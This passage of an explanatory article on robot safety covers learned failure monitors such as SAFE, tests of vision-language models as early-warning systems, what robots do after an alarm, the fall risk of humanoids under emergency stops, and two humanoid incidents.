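where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, and conformal prediction sets the margin $h_t$. A score that is normal while the fingers close on a towel may be a bad sign while the hand is still approaching it. The drawback is that the comparison depends on the clock. If someone holds the robot up for three seconds, the software compares its grasp with the wrong part of the earlier runs.

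Unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure. In one test, a robot trained on white and grey towels sometimes managed to clean up a spill with a green one. Agia found that a policy closed altered boxes 41% of the time, but monitors based on how unusual an image looks raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs.

For a vision-language-action model, which people may ask to do something new every day, this is a serious weakness. *SAFE* (2025) therefore learns from failures as well as successes. It takes the numbers $e_t$ from the policy's last internal layer, before the policy turns them into an action, and feeds them to a small network $g$:

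$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each contribution between 0 and 1. Training raises the score in failed rollouts and lowers it in successful ones. A person only has to label each rollout as a success or a failure, without finding when a failed one went wrong.

The idea is based on the observation that when one such model, π0-FAST, was failing, its internal numbers fell into the same region for quite different tasks. In one run, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

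In its simulated tests, *SAFE* kept some tasks out of the monitor's training. The percentages below show how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, with the score above | 81% | 78% |
| Best score from FAIL-Detect | 80% | 71% |
| STAC | 63% | 65% |

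On new tasks, SAFE still ranks more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. STAC's figures are low partly because the set-up allowed ten samples per query instead of the 32 to 256 that Agia used. STAC's figures also vary a lot between policies. On new tasks with π0-FAST, it reached 85%, slightly more than SAFE.

*SAFE* sets its threshold from successful runs on familiar tasks, so the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly hold on new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on the same method and aims to keep failure detection reliable when conditions shift after deployment.

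### Warnings that come too early

To prevent harm, an alarm has to sound before the robot fails, though a later one can still call someone to clean up. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose vision-language models can give such early warnings for mobile robots. They used recordings from three settings, including an indoor space with pedestrians and an outdoor crowd, with 34,912 images and 86 unsafe events. An event was unsafe if the robot touched something or came closer to it than a set distance, between 0.35 and 0.6 m depending on the robot.

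A useful warning has to leave enough time to stop:

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + T_{\text{brake}} + T_{\text{margin}} .$$

If these are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds, a warning less than two seconds before the event is too late. Farooq and colleagues also limit how early a warning may come, to at most five seconds before that deadline. A useful warning in this example therefore comes between two and seven seconds before the event.

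The best models gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. This is weak evidence that they could predict the events, because a monitor that constantly reports a possible danger would also warn before every event. The configuration with the most useful warnings gave them for only 19 events, or 22%. Its warnings came too early for 49 events and too late for 11, and seven events had no warning.

The models were even worse at recognising danger that was already present. None labelled more than 1.06% of the unsafe images as unsafe. The most accurate model was right on up to 73% of all images, but 72% of the images were safe, so always answering "safe" would have been nearly as accurate.

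The models had some disadvantages in this test. They were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, weren't trained for the task, and weren't given the distances that defined the labels. Farooq and colleagues also suggest that images taken close to a collision may be blurred or partly blocked. However, a laser scanner can measure these distances directly. A vision-language model would be more valuable for dangers that a scanner can't measure, such as a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove, but this study doesn't cover those.

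### After the alarm

The easiest response to an alarm is to try again. This works if the robot hasn't made a change it can't undo and the failure was due to chance, such as an unlucky noise sample. Retrying doesn't help when the cause persists. The policy that could only slide the recycling bin would have failed on the tenth attempt too. In such cases, the software can try a different method, if the policy has kept one, or move the arm back to a familiar position before trying again.

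Asking a person is better when the robot lacks information. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Ren and colleagues that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. A language model proposes several possible actions and rates each one. The robot then drops the actions rated below a threshold, which is calibrated on earlier situations so that the right action stays on the list, say, 95% of the time. If someone says "bring me the cup", the robot fetches the cup if only one remains on the list and asks which one if two remain.

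If a person needed a minute to respond to each alarm, the box-folding robot with 18 alarms an hour would take up 18 minutes of their time every hour, so one person could look after about three such robots. Most of that time would be spent on false alarms. Remote help also has to arrive before the situation gets worse, so the robot needs something safe to do while it waits.

Slowing down gives people more time to move away and softens any impact. But the motion may depend on speed. A robot that tosses parcels into a bin can't do so at a quarter of the speed, and a policy trained at normal speed may behave differently when its observations change more slowly.

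An arm bolted to a table can usually stop as a last resort, unless it is pinning someone. The monitor that triggers this stop doesn't need to be as dependable as a safety function, because a separate protective stop still works if the monitor misses a failure. A missed failure might then break a mug or waste an hour. This backup doesn't work for a robot that can't stop safely.

### When stopping means falling

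A two-legged robot's controller keeps making small corrections even when it is standing still, and while the robot walks, its weight is often outside the area its feet cover. If the power goes off and brakes lock the joints, a robot standing with its weight over its feet may stay upright, but one in the middle of a step tips over. If the joints go limp instead, the robot collapses.

The fall is quick. A simple model treats the robot as a weight at height $z$ on top of a stiff leg. A small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every period of

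$$\sqrt{z/g} = \sqrt{0.9/9.81} \approx 0.30\ \text{s},$$

for a weight 0.9 m above the floor. A lean of one degree becomes ten degrees in about 0.9 seconds. If a robot of 68 kg falls from there to the floor, it releases up to 600 joules, over 300 times the energy in the earlier example of an arm hitting a chest at the permitted speed. A robot 1.75 m tall can also reach anyone within about 1.75 m as it falls, possibly including the person whose approach caused the stop.

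Stopping in balance requires further movement. In the same model, a robot that moves at speed $v$ has to put its foot down at a distance

$$x = v\sqrt{z/g}$$

ahead of its weight to come to rest. At 1 m/s this is 0.30 m. If there is a box or someone's foot in that place, the robot needs another solution within a fraction of a second.

An emergency stop that cuts motor power only once the robot is stable solves this in principle. But until then, people's safety depends on the balance controller, which on many humanoids is itself a learned policy trained in simulation. When a learned policy has to bring the robot into its safe state, it is hard to keep AI out of the safety function.

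The robot must be able to sit down very reliably without falling. Suppose people's movements force it to sit down ten times an hour, and it falls once in 10,000 attempts. It would then fall 0.001 times an hour, which is a thousand times the limit for PL d. This comparison is too strict because not every fall hits someone, but a few weeks of practice in a laboratory could not close such a gap.

Designers can reduce their dependence on the learned controller. They can use a conventional balance controller as the trusted fallback in a Simplex arrangement, although it must also cope with a slippery floor or a shifting load. They can make the robot lighter or lower, or put it on a wide wheeled base, which removes most of the risk of falling but leaves the robot unable to climb stairs. They can also keep people far enough away that the robot would not hit them if it fell.

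### The planned standard and Digit 5

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that have to keep balancing themselves, whether they move on legs, on wheels or in some other way. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and publication is planned for 2028. Because the standard is limited to industrial robots, it won't set requirements for humanoids in homes.

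Agility's Digit 5, announced in September 2026, is an attempt to solve the problem before then. According to the announcement, the robot detects people nearby and can respond by moving aside, stopping or sitting down.

Once a robot is seated, it no longer has to balance, so cutting its power does little harm. But if sitting down takes two seconds, a person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. A robot 1.75 m tall would have to start sitting when the person is about 5 m away to finish before they are close enough for it to fall on them. In a busy aisle, it might spend much of the day sitting. Moving aside lets the robot keep working, but it needs free floor space and has to balance the whole time. The robot's separate safety controller can command either response, but both depend on the joints and the software that coordinates them.

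Most of this has only been announced so far. The independent assessment of the design doesn't show how often a finished robot overlooks a person or falls while sitting down. Nobody can certify Digit 5 to ISO 25785-1 yet, because the standard isn't final. The first customers will therefore have to rely on general machinery standards and their own risk assessments.

### Two incidents

In July 2025, a widely shared video showed a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing its arms and legs while it hung from a tether at REK, a company that stages robot fights. REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, said his team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, the policy was probably learned, since developers usually train such policies in simulation.

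The explanation is consistent with distribution shift. A balance policy learns that moving the legs changes how the body leans. When the robot hangs in the air, leg movements no longer have the effect they had in training, so the policy may keep commanding larger corrections that don't help. A monitor for unfamiliar observations might have raised an alarm. A much simpler rule could have prevented the incident by allowing the policy to start only when sensors in the feet measure the robot's weight.

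The other case is an allegation from a lawsuit. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. News reports on the lawsuit didn't establish whether a learned policy was controlling the robot at the time, but the danger to anyone nearby would have depended more on the force available to the arm than on the kind of software controlling it.
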